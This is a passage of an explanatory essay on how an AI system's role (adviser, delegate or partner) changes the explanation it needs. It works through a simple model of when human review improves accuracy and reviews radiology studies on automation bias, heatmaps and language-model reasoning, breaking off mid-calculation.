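# Decision-support and decision-making AI: how a system's role changes the explanation it needs

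## What an explanation is for, and three roles an AI system can play

Research on explainable artificial intelligence (AI) tries to make the workings and outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It goes back to the 1970s, when the leading programs were expert systems, collections of hand-written rules that could grow too large for their users to follow. The field revived around 2016, when deep neural networks, which learn their internal rules from data, had become very accurate but almost impossible to interpret. The European Union had also just adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, under which people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. Policymakers now broadly agree that AI should be explainable, but they agree much less on what that requires of a program that marks suspicious spots on a scan for a doctor, or of one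 that turns down loan applications without human oversight.

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, proposed that the explanation an AI system needs should depend on context, including the system's role. Their paper, from the engineering school Telecom Paris, combines computer science, law and economics.

### The claim about roles

In a short passage on roles, Beaudouin and colleagues write that a system in a decision-support role might require a different degree of explanation from one that makes decisions. Their example is an expert radiologist, who might be able to recognise when an automated analysis tool is likely to misbehave, in which case "explanation might not be as necessary". They cite no experiment for this example and hedge each step with "might". They add that a partner will require a different explanation from a delegate,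 and that diagnosing a failure will probably require a different one from continuous interaction.

A radiologist who can tell when a tool is about to go wrong already knows a good deal about how it generally behaves, whether from long use or from its documentation. So the example shows, at most, that general knowledge of a system can replace an explanation of each output, not that experts need no explanation at all.

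A year earlier, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, had come close to the opposite ranking. They grade explanations as critical, beneficial or not helpful. They see no need for an explanation where a person fully controls the machine, as with a remotely operated robot, or where the machine has full control, particularly if the reason for its decision is obvious. They call explanation critical where the system supports a person's task, as in medical diagnosis, because someone has to decide whether to accept the suggestion. The two positions can be reconciled to some extent, because they assume different users. Rosenfeld and Richardson have in mind a user with no other basis for accepting or refusing the advice, while Beaudouin and colleagues imagine one who has such a basis. The remaining disagreement is over whether real experts can tell good advice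 from bad without an explanation, which is an empirical question.

### Choosing an explanation, and paying for it

Beaudouin and colleagues propose a three-step method. The first step is to describe the context: who will receive the explanation and how much time and expertise they have, what harm the system could do, what the law requires, and whether the system needs an explanation to operate at all (for example, to obtain a safety certificate). The second is to look at the technical tools. Some work after the fact, by altering the input and observing how the output changes, or by drawing a saliency map that highlights the parts of an image that most affected the result. Others build understandable rules into the system from the start. The third step is to choose the form and level of explanation based on the first two steps and the costs.

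They count seven kinds of cost:

- designing the explanation function
- losing predictive accuracy
- creating and storing logs of decisions
- exposing trade secrets
- conflicting with other aims, such as security (a fraud detector that explains itself also instructs fraudsters)
- binding the decision-maker to the same reasons in future
- slowing innovation

Beaudouin and colleagues consider an explanation socially useful only when its total benefits to society exceed these costs. The benefits rise with the harm the system can do, so an investigation into a serious accident justifies far more explanation than a question about why Netflix recommended a series. The costs can also be large. They report estimates that existing controls lead to the seizure of less than 1 percent of criminal fund transfers, and that banks cite explainability as one reason for not adopting better detection software.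 They acknowledge that many of these benefits and costs are hard to measure and score them only as low, medium or high, so the rule is more a way to organise an argument than a calculation.

### Three roles

In the *adviser* role, also called decision support, the system gives advice on a case and a person makes the decision. In the *delegate* role, also called decision-making, the system decides or acts in a person's place, without anyone reviewing each case first. In the *partner* role, the system and a person work on the same task, continuously adjusting to each other. The role depends on how people use the system, not on its technology. For example, the same credit model is an adviser if a loan officer reads its score and decides, and a delegate if the score alone triggers a refusal.

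Engineers have long sorted machines by how much they leave to people. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up a ten-level scale of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined it by separating types of function, so that a machine might gather and analyse information largely alone while a person makes the decision. They also stressed that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of companies' in-house AI agents, links the undersea scale and the levels of driving automation to a newer scale for software agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) set out that newer scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, naming five levels after the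 user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. The agent works as a partner to a collaborator and as a delegate for an observer. For an approver, it asks permission in specified risky situations and otherwise acts as a delegate.

### Kinds of explanation

A *local explanation* gives the reasons for a system's output in a particular case. Beaudouin and colleagues borrow a test from earlier work by Doshi-Velez and others. To pass it, an explanation has to do at least one of three things: identify what mattered most to the outcome, show whether the outcome would have been different if one particular input had been different (a counterfactual explanation), or account for why the system treated two apparently similar people or cases differently.

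A *global explanation* covers how the system works in general, including what its developers built it from and where it fails. Beaudouin and colleagues compare it to a car's user manual. Wisconsin's supreme court in effect ordered one in 2016, after a judge had consulted COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, when passing sentence. The court upheld the sentence but required such scores to carry a warning about their limits, including that the population used to develop the score may differ from the local one. The warning is a global explanation because it describes the score in general and contains nothing about any particular defendant. It is meant to help judges, whom the system advises, be appropriately sceptical of the score.

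An *accountability explanation* is used after the event to establish what happened and who is responsible for it. It can contain far more detail than anyone could use during the task. For example, a car crash investigator may need a full record of the vehicle's processing, while the driver only needed to know that the vehicle had not detected the cyclist.

Any of these is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the output. Rosenfeld and Richardson distinguish faithful explanation from justification, which gives reasons to accept an output and need not be connected to how the system reached it. Many after-the-fact tools fall somewhere between the two. Beaudouin and colleagues describe those that imitate a system from outside as making an educated guess, with no guarantee that it matches how the system actually works.

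Neither kind of account is the same as a check. *Verification* means comparing an output with evidence that does not come from the system, as when a doctor takes a biopsy of a spot that software has flagged. *Validation* means testing the system's accuracy on a defined population, before or during use. (Software engineers use both words somewhat differently.)

### Two ways to misuse advice

A person who gets advice can follow it when it is wrong (*over-reliance*) or reject it when it is right (*under-reliance*). *Automation bias* is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions. Beaudouin and colleagues expect a form of this bias in which users become more likely to place undue confidence in a system as it becomes more reliable.

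Researchers count these errors differently. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of wrong-advice cases in which the person's decision matches the AI's. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) counts only cases in which the person was right at first and then switched. The definitions differ over cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake independently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cautions that when the person and the AI agreed from the outset, nobody can infer whether the person relied on the advice.

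Under-reliance on AI can be a larger error than over-reliance, which gets most of the attention. The question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to be helped, and the AI misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started out right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found much stronger resistance to advice in *Beyond AI advice*, which pooled more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When correct advice conflicted with people's first judgement, they adopted it only 34 percent of the time. When the conflicting advice was wrong, they rejected it 80 percent of the time.

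### What review adds: a small model

Whether human review improves on the system alone depends on how these errors balance. A simple model, devised here as an illustration, shows how. Let *a* be the share of the system's advice that is right. Let *k* be the share of right advice after which the person's final answer is right, and *c* the share of wrong advice after which it is still right. Person and system together then have an accuracy of

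a·k + (1 − a)·c

A delegate's accuracy is simply *a*. Review therefore helps only if

(1 − a)·c > a·(1 − k)

The left side represents the system's errors that the person corrects, and the right side represents the correct outputs that the person spoils. Suppose the advice is right 90 percent of the time and the reviewer spoils 5 percent of the right advice. The reviewer then has to correct more than 45 percent of the errors for review to do more good than harm. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, the reviewer has to correct more than 95 percent of the errors. At 99 percent, even correcting every error would not make up for the damage. A good system is therefore hard to improve through human review, and harder still if Beaudouin and colleagues are right that reliability leads to undue confidence, because *c* then falls as *a* rises.

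The model treats every mistake as equally bad, but missing a cancer is worse than ordering a needless biopsy. A reviewer who lowers overall accuracy may therefore still be worth having if the remaining errors are less harmful.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls the left side of the condition the opportunity and the right side the risk. Berger and colleagues give a more detailed version, which calculates *k* and *c* from the person's own accuracy and the rates at which that person gives way to right and to wrong advice. In their averages, the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. People disagreed with it when it was right in 21 percent of all cases, and when it was wrong in 13 percent. Combined with the 34 and 80 percent above, these figures suggest that review corrected the AI in roughly 10 cases in a hundred and introduced errors in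 roughly 14, so advised people were a few percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. In some of the datasets, though, advised people did better than the AI.

In a lie-detection experiment in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people guided by a model that was right 90 percent of the time were right only 76 percent of the time. The paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that collaboration tends to help where people outperform the AI and to hurt where the AI is better alone.

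How often people follow an AI's advice is, on its own, a poor measure of how well they decide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right two times in three and people who follow it two times in three. They score 100 percent if they overrule it exactly when it is wrong, but 33.3 percent if they overrule it only when it is right.

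### What a local explanation can change

A local explanation that a person sees before deciding can change *k* and *c* but not *a*. (Designers who choose a less accurate model because it is easier to explain do lower *a*, which is the second item on the list above.) An explanation that only makes advice more persuasive will raise *k* and lower *c* together. To do better, it has to help people tell right advice from wrong.

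The trials so far mostly show the first effect. Shi and colleagues had people judge AI outputs on nearly 4,000 safety-related items, and used the most common answer of three raters. In one condition, the raters saw three candidate answers from a model, each with a short rationale. Compared with unaided raters, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher on items the model alone got right, but fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent on items it got wrong. These changes nearly offset each other, so overall accuracy moved only from 62.5 to 61.7 percent. These are comparisons between conditions and don't establish cause. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a milder result of the same kind: seeing a model's top two answers added 17.4 points where the model was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. In *From Text to Trust*, analysis written by a language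 model did not significantly change accuracy or either kind of misplaced reliance. Across 16 conditions with explained advice, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall gain in people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

One exception suggests that it might help to show people the evidence an AI has gathered and leave out its verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), fact-checkers received several forms of help from an AI assistant, and this was the only one that improved their accuracy when the assistant was right without reducing it when the assistant was wrong. It is closer to verification than to explanation, since the fact-checkers could weigh the sources themselves.

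Changing the decision procedure may improve accuracy more than changing the explanation. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a scheme in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person decides when they disagree. The scheme was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and outperformed advice with explanations in 11 of the 16 conditions. It requires a second person in between 22 and 49 percent of cases.

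### When nobody reviews the case

For a delegate, *k* and *c* do not exist. Nobody reads the explanation before the output takes effect, so its value must come from something other than making that decision more accurate.

Some explanations are needed before a system is used, when someone must decide whether to authorise it. In an example from Beaudouin and colleagues, a saliency map may show that a program that seems to recognise wolves is really responding to snow in the background. Average accuracy on test data can hide such a flaw.

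People also need explanations after a decision, when they contest it. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a 2017 Houston case in which a federal court held that teachers ranked by a scoring algorithm needed enough access to its equations and assumptions to replicate their scores and challenge mistakes. In 2020 a court in The Hague objected to a Dutch system for predicting social security fraud, partly because people could not challenge its unexplained risk reports and the court itself could not check them for discrimination.

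Auditors have a different need. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who approves each decision, from one *on* the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The last arrangement scales well, but the human notices harm to individuals late. It also requires a record of what the system did, whereas a record of its predictions was once enough. Keeping such records can conflict with other duties. Beaudouin and colleagues note that automated border gates in Europe generally should not store personal data, so a traveller whom the gate turns away may never learn why, and researchers may be unable to test whether it fails more often on some skin colours. Auditors' findings can raise *a*, but only for later cases, once someone has fixed the system.

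### When the work is continuous

The formula does not suit an AI partner, because there is no single piece of advice followed by a single decision. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, treat explanation in such settings as a dialogue in which both sides adapt. They draw on teamwork research for rules for machines as team players. The machine should be predictable and open to direction, signal its status and intentions, and respond to the same signals from the people it works with. Much of this is explanation only in the limited sense of showing what the machine is about to do, and it has to arrive while the person can still adjust.

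## Radiologists advised by an image-reading system

Beaudouin and colleagues imagined a radiologist who can tell when an analysis tool is likely to be wrong, and who may therefore need less explanation from it. Researchers can test a similar ability by showing radiologists incorrect advice and counting how often they repeat the error in their diagnosis. Several teams have done this in recent years, mostly with small groups of participants and often with advice made up for the study. In most of these experiments, radiologists missed many of the errors. Experienced radiologists were somewhat less likely to be misled, while explanations helped much less consistently.

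### How often experts catch a wrong suggestion

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

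| Readers | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Overall, if 70% of suggestions are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column applies the accuracy formula from the previous section. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70 percent. Only the very experienced readers did better, by about one point, and they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the system's advice was wrong.

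*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers the design strong but warns against applying the figures to practice, because the readers were responding to a simulated product. The comparison between groups is probably more informative than the absolute numbers, and newer work has found a similar pattern. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the software had marked harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63.3 percent of the time without the marks, but only 23.3 percent of the time with them. Very experienced readers did so 63.3 percent of the time in both conditions. Each figure rests on only 30 ratings.

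Trainees show a similar gap. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, found that misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant breast cases. Accuracy stayed about the same among residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Skill may explain part of the gap, since the early-stage residents graded only 44 percent of malignant cases correctly even when the AI was right.

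The evidence so far is fairly favourable to the premise, at least for senior radiologists and false alarms. A false alarm gives the reader a spot to look at. When the software misses something, the reader gets no such prompt, and even long experience may not help much. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the cancers the system missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI.

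On healthy cases that the system had wrongly flagged, the radiologists' specificity (the share of healthy cases they cleared) rose from 21 to 39 percent with the system's marks. The marks came with suspicion scores, and low scores may have reassured the radiologists. The system displayed anything that scored 10 or more out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press account of the full study, describes a healthy mammogram on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unaided. Only two did so when they saw the AI's marks, which scored 35 and 10.

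The team had deliberately included many errors (28 of the 60 cases), and every reader saw the AI in the second round, so the size of the effect in ordinary screening is uncertain. Eye-tracking offers a partial explanation for the missed cancers. Readers fixed their gaze on these cases slightly less often with the AI than without it (0.44 against 0.47 times a second). *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) describes what may be a benefit of the same habit. With AI support, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient, but it could lead them to miss a cancer outside those areas.

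The best evidence in the radiologists' favour comes from a placebo test. In *Development and Validation of a Sham-AI Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system designed to be useless. Among 300 patients, it found none of the 50 who had aneurysms and raised false alarms for 24 percent of the others. Twenty-eight radiologists read some scans with this system and others with a real one that found 96 percent of the aneurysms. They did not know which system they were using. The published counts imply that they caught about 59 percent of aneurysms on their own, 56 percent with the sham and 77 percent with the real system. After seeing the sham's output, they abandoned only 44 of 823 correct detections.

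The researchers conclude that the sham did not compromise performance. The loss of 2.6 points was within the margin they treated as acceptable, but its confidence interval (1.4 to 3.8 points) excludes zero, so the sham probably did a little harm. That loss is much smaller than the 32-point fall that Taib and colleagues measured. The two experiments used different organs, readers and designs, and neither shows why the results differ so much. The sham experiment also did not compare explained with unexplained output, so it provides no evidence on whether explanations protect anyone.

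Radiologists may also be warier of an AI's opinion than of a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined a procedure in which a second reader reviews a first reader's opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI rather than a human. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8 percent, against 85.0 percent with a human), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

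Most of these experiments test the premise unfairly in one respect. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a radiologist who knows the tool well enough to anticipate its failures, but a participant using an invented system for the first time can't know where it tends to fail and can only check each suggestion against the image. That check is valuable, but it requires the radiologist to do much of the diagnostic work that the tool was supposed to assist with.

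### What boxes and heatmaps show

Most explanations in medical imaging mark a region of the scan. The simplest is a box around the region behind the suggestion. A saliency map uses colours instead, usually as a heatmap over the scan. Grad-CAM, a common way to produce one, works backwards from the network's diagnosis to calculate how strongly each feature in the last image-processing layer affects the score for that diagnosis. It then combines the features according to those weights and lays the result over the original image. The heatmap is coarse because that layer holds a much less detailed version of the scan.

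Both are local explanations, and they show where a system found something but not what it found. Some programs that detect a collapsed lung, for example, have learned to look for the chest drain that doctors insert to treat one. A heatmap may reveal this by highlighting the drain. But if the drain lies next to the collapsed area, a coarse heatmap may look sensible because it doesn't separate the two.

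*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which matches what a clinician expects, from a faithful one. A radiologist looking at an explanation can judge only whether it is plausible. The paper describes a plausible but unfaithful heatmap as the most worrying case, because it looks exactly like a faithful one. It also describes an experiment in which Adebayo and others scrambled what a network had learned, layer by layer. Several popular methods still produced similar heatmaps, which largely traced edges and textures in the image.

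Heatmaps can also be poor at locating abnormalities, which they appear to do well. In a mammography test that Aktas and colleagues cite, the hottest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the expert-outlined lesion only 41 percent of the time, and two related methods did worse. Harvard Catalyst, Harvard's centre for clinical research, reports a comparison on chest X-rays in which heatmap tools consistently located abnormalities less well than radiologists did. Of 179 deep-learning studies in radiology that included explanations, published between 2016 and early 2021, only one used a formal measure of the explanations' quality.

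### Boxes against comparison images

A team led from Johns Hopkins University ran a much larger experiment between April and September 2022 and published it in November 2024. The 220 participants were US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 from internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters of the participants were residents, and the median time in practice was three years.

Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays. They first looked at the image alone and then saw advice from a tool described to them as comparable to an expert. Radiologists had actually prepared both the advice and its explanations. Six of the eight suggestions were right and two were wrong, and which cases had the wrong advice varied by physician. Some physicians saw a box around the relevant part of the X-ray. Others saw the X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the tool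 had found the two similar. The physicians could then accept, edit or discard the advice.

The team calls the boxes local explanations and the comparison images global ones, because it holds that a comparison shows how the tool generally reaches its outputs. But by the definitions in the previous section, a comparison image is closer to a local explanation, since it gives a reason for one output and contains nothing about the tool's accuracy or weak spots. The experiment therefore compares two ways of justifying a single suggestion, and does not test the general knowledge of the tool that would let an expert do without such a justification.

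When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes reached the correct diagnosis 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for those shown comparison images. When it was wrong, both groups misdiagnosed about three in four cases. Their accuracy was 23.6 percent with boxes and 26.1 percent with comparison images, a difference small enough to be chance.

The averages combine cases with very different results. When the tool reported congested lung veins instead of pneumonia, 24 of 45 physicians still gave the right diagnosis. When it reported a nodule instead of a broken rib, only 8 of 58 did. Physicians got the rib fracture wrong nearly half the time even with correct advice, so they may have had little chance of spotting the tool's error.

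Physicians also spent about as long on wrong advice as on right advice, 19 to 20 seconds when it came with boxes and around 23 when it came with comparison images. A physician who sensed that the tool was wrong would presumably have slowed down.

#### Simple trust

The team proposes that boxes had an advantage because of what it calls *simple trust*, a measure of how quickly a physician's final diagnosis agrees or disagrees with the advice. Quick agreement gives a high positive score, quick disagreement gives a strongly negative one, and long consideration brings the score close to zero either way. Boxes increased simple trust by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong.

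The team interprets this as reliance without verification. The measure alone does not establish that, because a box also speeds up checking by showing the reader where to look. But if the boxes had mainly sped up checking, physicians should have been quicker to reject bad advice, and the scores for bad advice should have fallen. Instead, those scores rose, so the boxes seem to have made advice more persuasive without making errors easier to see. However, with only two wrong suggestions per physician, the experiment had limited power to detect a resulting loss of accuracy.

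#### Expertise and stated confidence

Every suggestion came with a confidence figure between 65 and 94 percent. When the advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with comparison images only if the stated confidence was high (80 percent or more), while radiologists did so only if it was low. The team suggests that non-experts find boxes especially persuasive when the stated confidence is high, and that experts are especially sceptical of comparison images when it is low.

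Two features of the design complicate this. The team drew tighter boxes and chose more typical comparison images for high-confidence suggestions, so a physician who saw low confidence also saw a vaguer explanation. The team also assigned the confidence figures at random, so unlike a well-calibrated tool's figures, they contained no information about whether a suggestion was right. The experiment therefore can't show how much real confidence figures help.

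Radiologists had some sense of when the advice was bad. Both they and the other doctors rated wrong suggestions as less useful than right ones, but the gap was about three times as large among radiologists. The accuracy figures above pool both groups, so it is unclear how much this improved the radiologists' diagnoses.

### What the physicians' review was worth

These results can go straight into the accuracy formula. Six of every eight suggestions were right, so *a* = 0.75. With boxes, *k* = 0.928 and *c* = 0.236, which gives

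0.75 × 0.928 + 0.25 × 0.236 ≈ 0.755

With comparison images, *k* = 0.853 and *c* = 0.261, which gives

0.75 × 0.853 + 0.25 × 0.261 ≈ 0.705

The advice alone was right 75 percent of the time. Physicians with boxes were half a percentage point more accurate than the advice, and physicians with comparison images were 4.5 points less accurate. In every hundred cases, physicians with boxes corrected about 6 errors and replaced about 5 correct suggestions with wrong answers. Those with comparison images corrected between 6 and 7 errors but replaced 11 correct suggestions with wrong answers. Physicians did better with boxes entirely because they rejected fewer correct suggestions.

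Now suppose that the tool were right 95 percent of the time and that *k* and *c* stayed the same:

| | Tool right 75% of the time | Tool right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 75% | 95% |
| Physician with boxes | about 75.5% | about 89.3% |
| Physician with comparison images | about 70.5% | about 82.3% |

Review would now lower accuracy by nearly 6 points with boxes and nearly 13 with comparison images. The break-even point is where a·k + (1 − a)·c equals *a*, or

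a = c / (1 − k + c)

This comes to about 77 percent for boxes and 64 percent for comparison images. If the tool's accuracy were above those levels, physicians who behaved as these did would make its results worse.

This is not a reliable forecast for hospitals. The participants were mostly trainees, and two in five were not radiologists. Senior radiologists might well correct more errors, as the very experienced readers did in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. The advice was also simulated. A real tool may err more often on images that humans also find difficult, which would lower *c*, or it may make mistakes that any radiologist would notice, which would raise *c*.

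The assumption that *k* and *c* stay fixed is probably the weakest part of the calculation. As physicians gain confidence in a tool, they may correct fewer of its errors (a lower *c*), but they should also keep more of its good suggestions (a higher *k*). If they spoiled only 1 percent of a 95-percent-accurate tool's good suggestions, they would need to correct just over 19 percent of its errors to be more accurate than the tool alone. Reviewing an accurate tool can therefore still help, provided the reviewer leaves good advice alone almost every time.

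### Advice with and without an explanation

Every physician in the Johns Hopkins experiment saw an explanation of some kind, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation is better than none. In an earlier study, published in 2023 by Susanne Gaube's group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, annotations on chest X-rays significantly improved the readings of internal and emergency medicine doctors but improved those of radiologists only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. This fits the idea that experts need explanations less. But the advice in that comparison was correct, so the result concerns *k* and doesn't show whether annotations help doctors catch errors.

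*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) compared advice with and without explanations. Twenty Dutch radiologists looked for lung nodules (small growths that may be cancerous) on seven CT scans each, first alone and then with an AI system's findings. Half of them also saw each nodule's size, solidity, margin and location, supposedly the basis for the system's verdict. Across both groups, radiologists changed their estimate of malignancy in 32 of 140 assessments and their follow-up advice in 12. Those who saw the explanations did not change their assessments significantly more or less often than the others. With ten people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference.

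Trust in the system fell among the radiologists who saw explanations, though this didn't visibly change what they did. Ewals and colleagues think trust can fall when the listed features do not consistently support the system's verdict. If so, the fall may have been justified, since the radiologists had found a real reason for doubt.

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations three times: unaided, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus Grad-CAM heatmaps. The team secretly shifted 30 percent of the AI's grades by one category. When readers saw the advice before making up their minds, they followed the altered grade in 36.1 percent of cases without heatmaps and in 17.8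 percent with them. The least experienced readers improved most, from 41.7 to 20.0 percent. With heatmaps, the most experienced still made biased decisions in about one altered case in six.

Halving the error rate would be a large benefit, but this result conflicts with most of the others here. The study had few readers, and the heatmap phase always came last, so they were seeing each examination for the third time, though at least a month after the previous reading. The simulated errors may also have been easier to spot than real ones. The team altered the AI's grades, but the heatmaps appear to have come from the unaltered model. If so, a reader could have noticed a mismatch between a wrong grade and a map that reflected the right one. When a real system makes a mistake, the same faulty processing produces both the grade and the map, so there may be no mismatch.

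The experiment also tested a popular safeguard, having radiologists record their own opinion before they see the AI's, but it made little difference. Without heatmaps, readers who had formed an opinion first still revised it towards the wrong grade in 33.9 percent of altered cases, and readers who saw the advice first followed it in 36.1 percent. Pesapane's team nevertheless includes an initial unaided reading among its suggestions for a safer workflow.

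### What radiologists ask for

Radiologists tend to like explanations whether or not the explanations change their decisions. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten specialists with an average of 14.7 years' experience to judge from whole-body scans how far lung cancer had spread. A mock AI system suggested a stage for each patient. Each specialist then saw three kinds of explanation, one per case: a heatmap, a plot of general concepts the system had supposedly learned, and a decision tree showing its rules.

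The specialists rated how willing they would be to adopt the system with each type of explanation, on a five-point scale where 3 meant no more willing than without explanations. The median ratings were 5.0 for heatmaps, 4.5 for concept plots and 4.0 for decision trees. Six of the specialists ranked heatmaps first, mainly because they were easy to use. But across all these cases, only one specialist changed a staging decision after seeing an explanation.

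The explanations may still have been useful. Many of the initial decisions may have been right, and Baskerville and colleagues point out that a suggested stage alone often shows which lesions the system has counted. The favourable ratings should also be discounted somewhat, because all ten participants co-wrote the paper. The test of usefulness also compared their ratings with the lowest point on the scale, so almost any answer other than "not useful" counted in favour.

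In the interviews, the concept plots showed that the mock system used crude reasoning, such as classifying tumours by their distance from the main one. Participants often blamed the explanation instead of the system, and most ranked the plots last. A vendor who designed explanations around these preferences might drop the ones that reveal faults. The Johns Hopkins experiment gives another reason not to rely on users' opinions, because the type of explanation affected physicians' accuracy and speed but had no clear effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt.

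Some proposals aim instead to give radiologists the kind of knowledge that Beaudouin and colleagues' expert already has. In an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests teaching users how a system reasons, showing them the probability of each output, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, wants radiologists to understand a model's origins, its calibration and failure modes in the local population, and its effect on their own perception.

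Ewals and colleagues came closest to testing this. Before their experiment, every radiologist took a tutorial on the system's abilities and pitfalls, with examples of obvious cancers, false alarms and missed nodules. Their understanding of the system improved significantly. But because everyone took a tutorial, the experiment could not show whether that understanding helped them catch more of the system's errors.

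## Radiologists given a language model's written reasoning

A large language model, which learns to write from huge amounts of text, can give reasons for a diagnosis in words rather than with a box or heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than radiologists with no AI help. This is the strongest recent evidence against the view that experts need less explanation, because the participants averaged 13.6 years of medical experience and specialists gained too. It is less clear why accuracy rose.

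### The experiment

In late 2025, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case consisted of a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

- 24 had no AI help
- 24 saw one diagnosis with little or no explanation
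- 30 saw a ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification
- 23 saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote all the advice, and the researchers left its mistakes in. One patient was a 59-year-old woman with growths in her liver and a mass in an eye that had been blind for years. The correct diagnosis was melanoma of the eye. The step-by-step version went through her symptoms and scans before giving a diagnosis of melanoma that had spread. The ranked list put a different cancer first and did not include melanoma.

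| | Plain diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first item), 80% (any item) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no help | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis (explanation correct / flawed) | 90.1% / 81.2% | 87.7% / 75.0% | 90.8% / 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis (explanation correct / flawed) | 25.0% / 30.6% | 63.3% / 80.0% | no such cases / 30.4% |

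For the ranked list, "followed" means the radiologist gave the first item as the diagnosis. Only the gain from reasoning was statistically significant. Reasoning also beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the ranked list by 9.7 points.

### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues think that seeing the model's reasoning helps radiologists judge whether the model is right, and so override it when it is wrong. The comparison with the ranked list supports this, but the comparison with the plain diagnosis does not, because radiologists followed wrong advice about three times in ten whether they saw the plain diagnosis or one with reasoning.

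The advantage over the plain diagnosis seems to come from cases that the model got right. The published percentages and group sizes imply that radiologists given the plain diagnosis agreed with it in 320 of the 360 readings where it was right (88.9 percent). With reasoning, they agreed in 340 of 368 (92.4 percent). The first part of the accuracy formula, a·k, is then

0.75 × 0.889 ≈ 0.667 for the plain diagnosis

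0.80 × 0.924 ≈ 0.739 for reasoning

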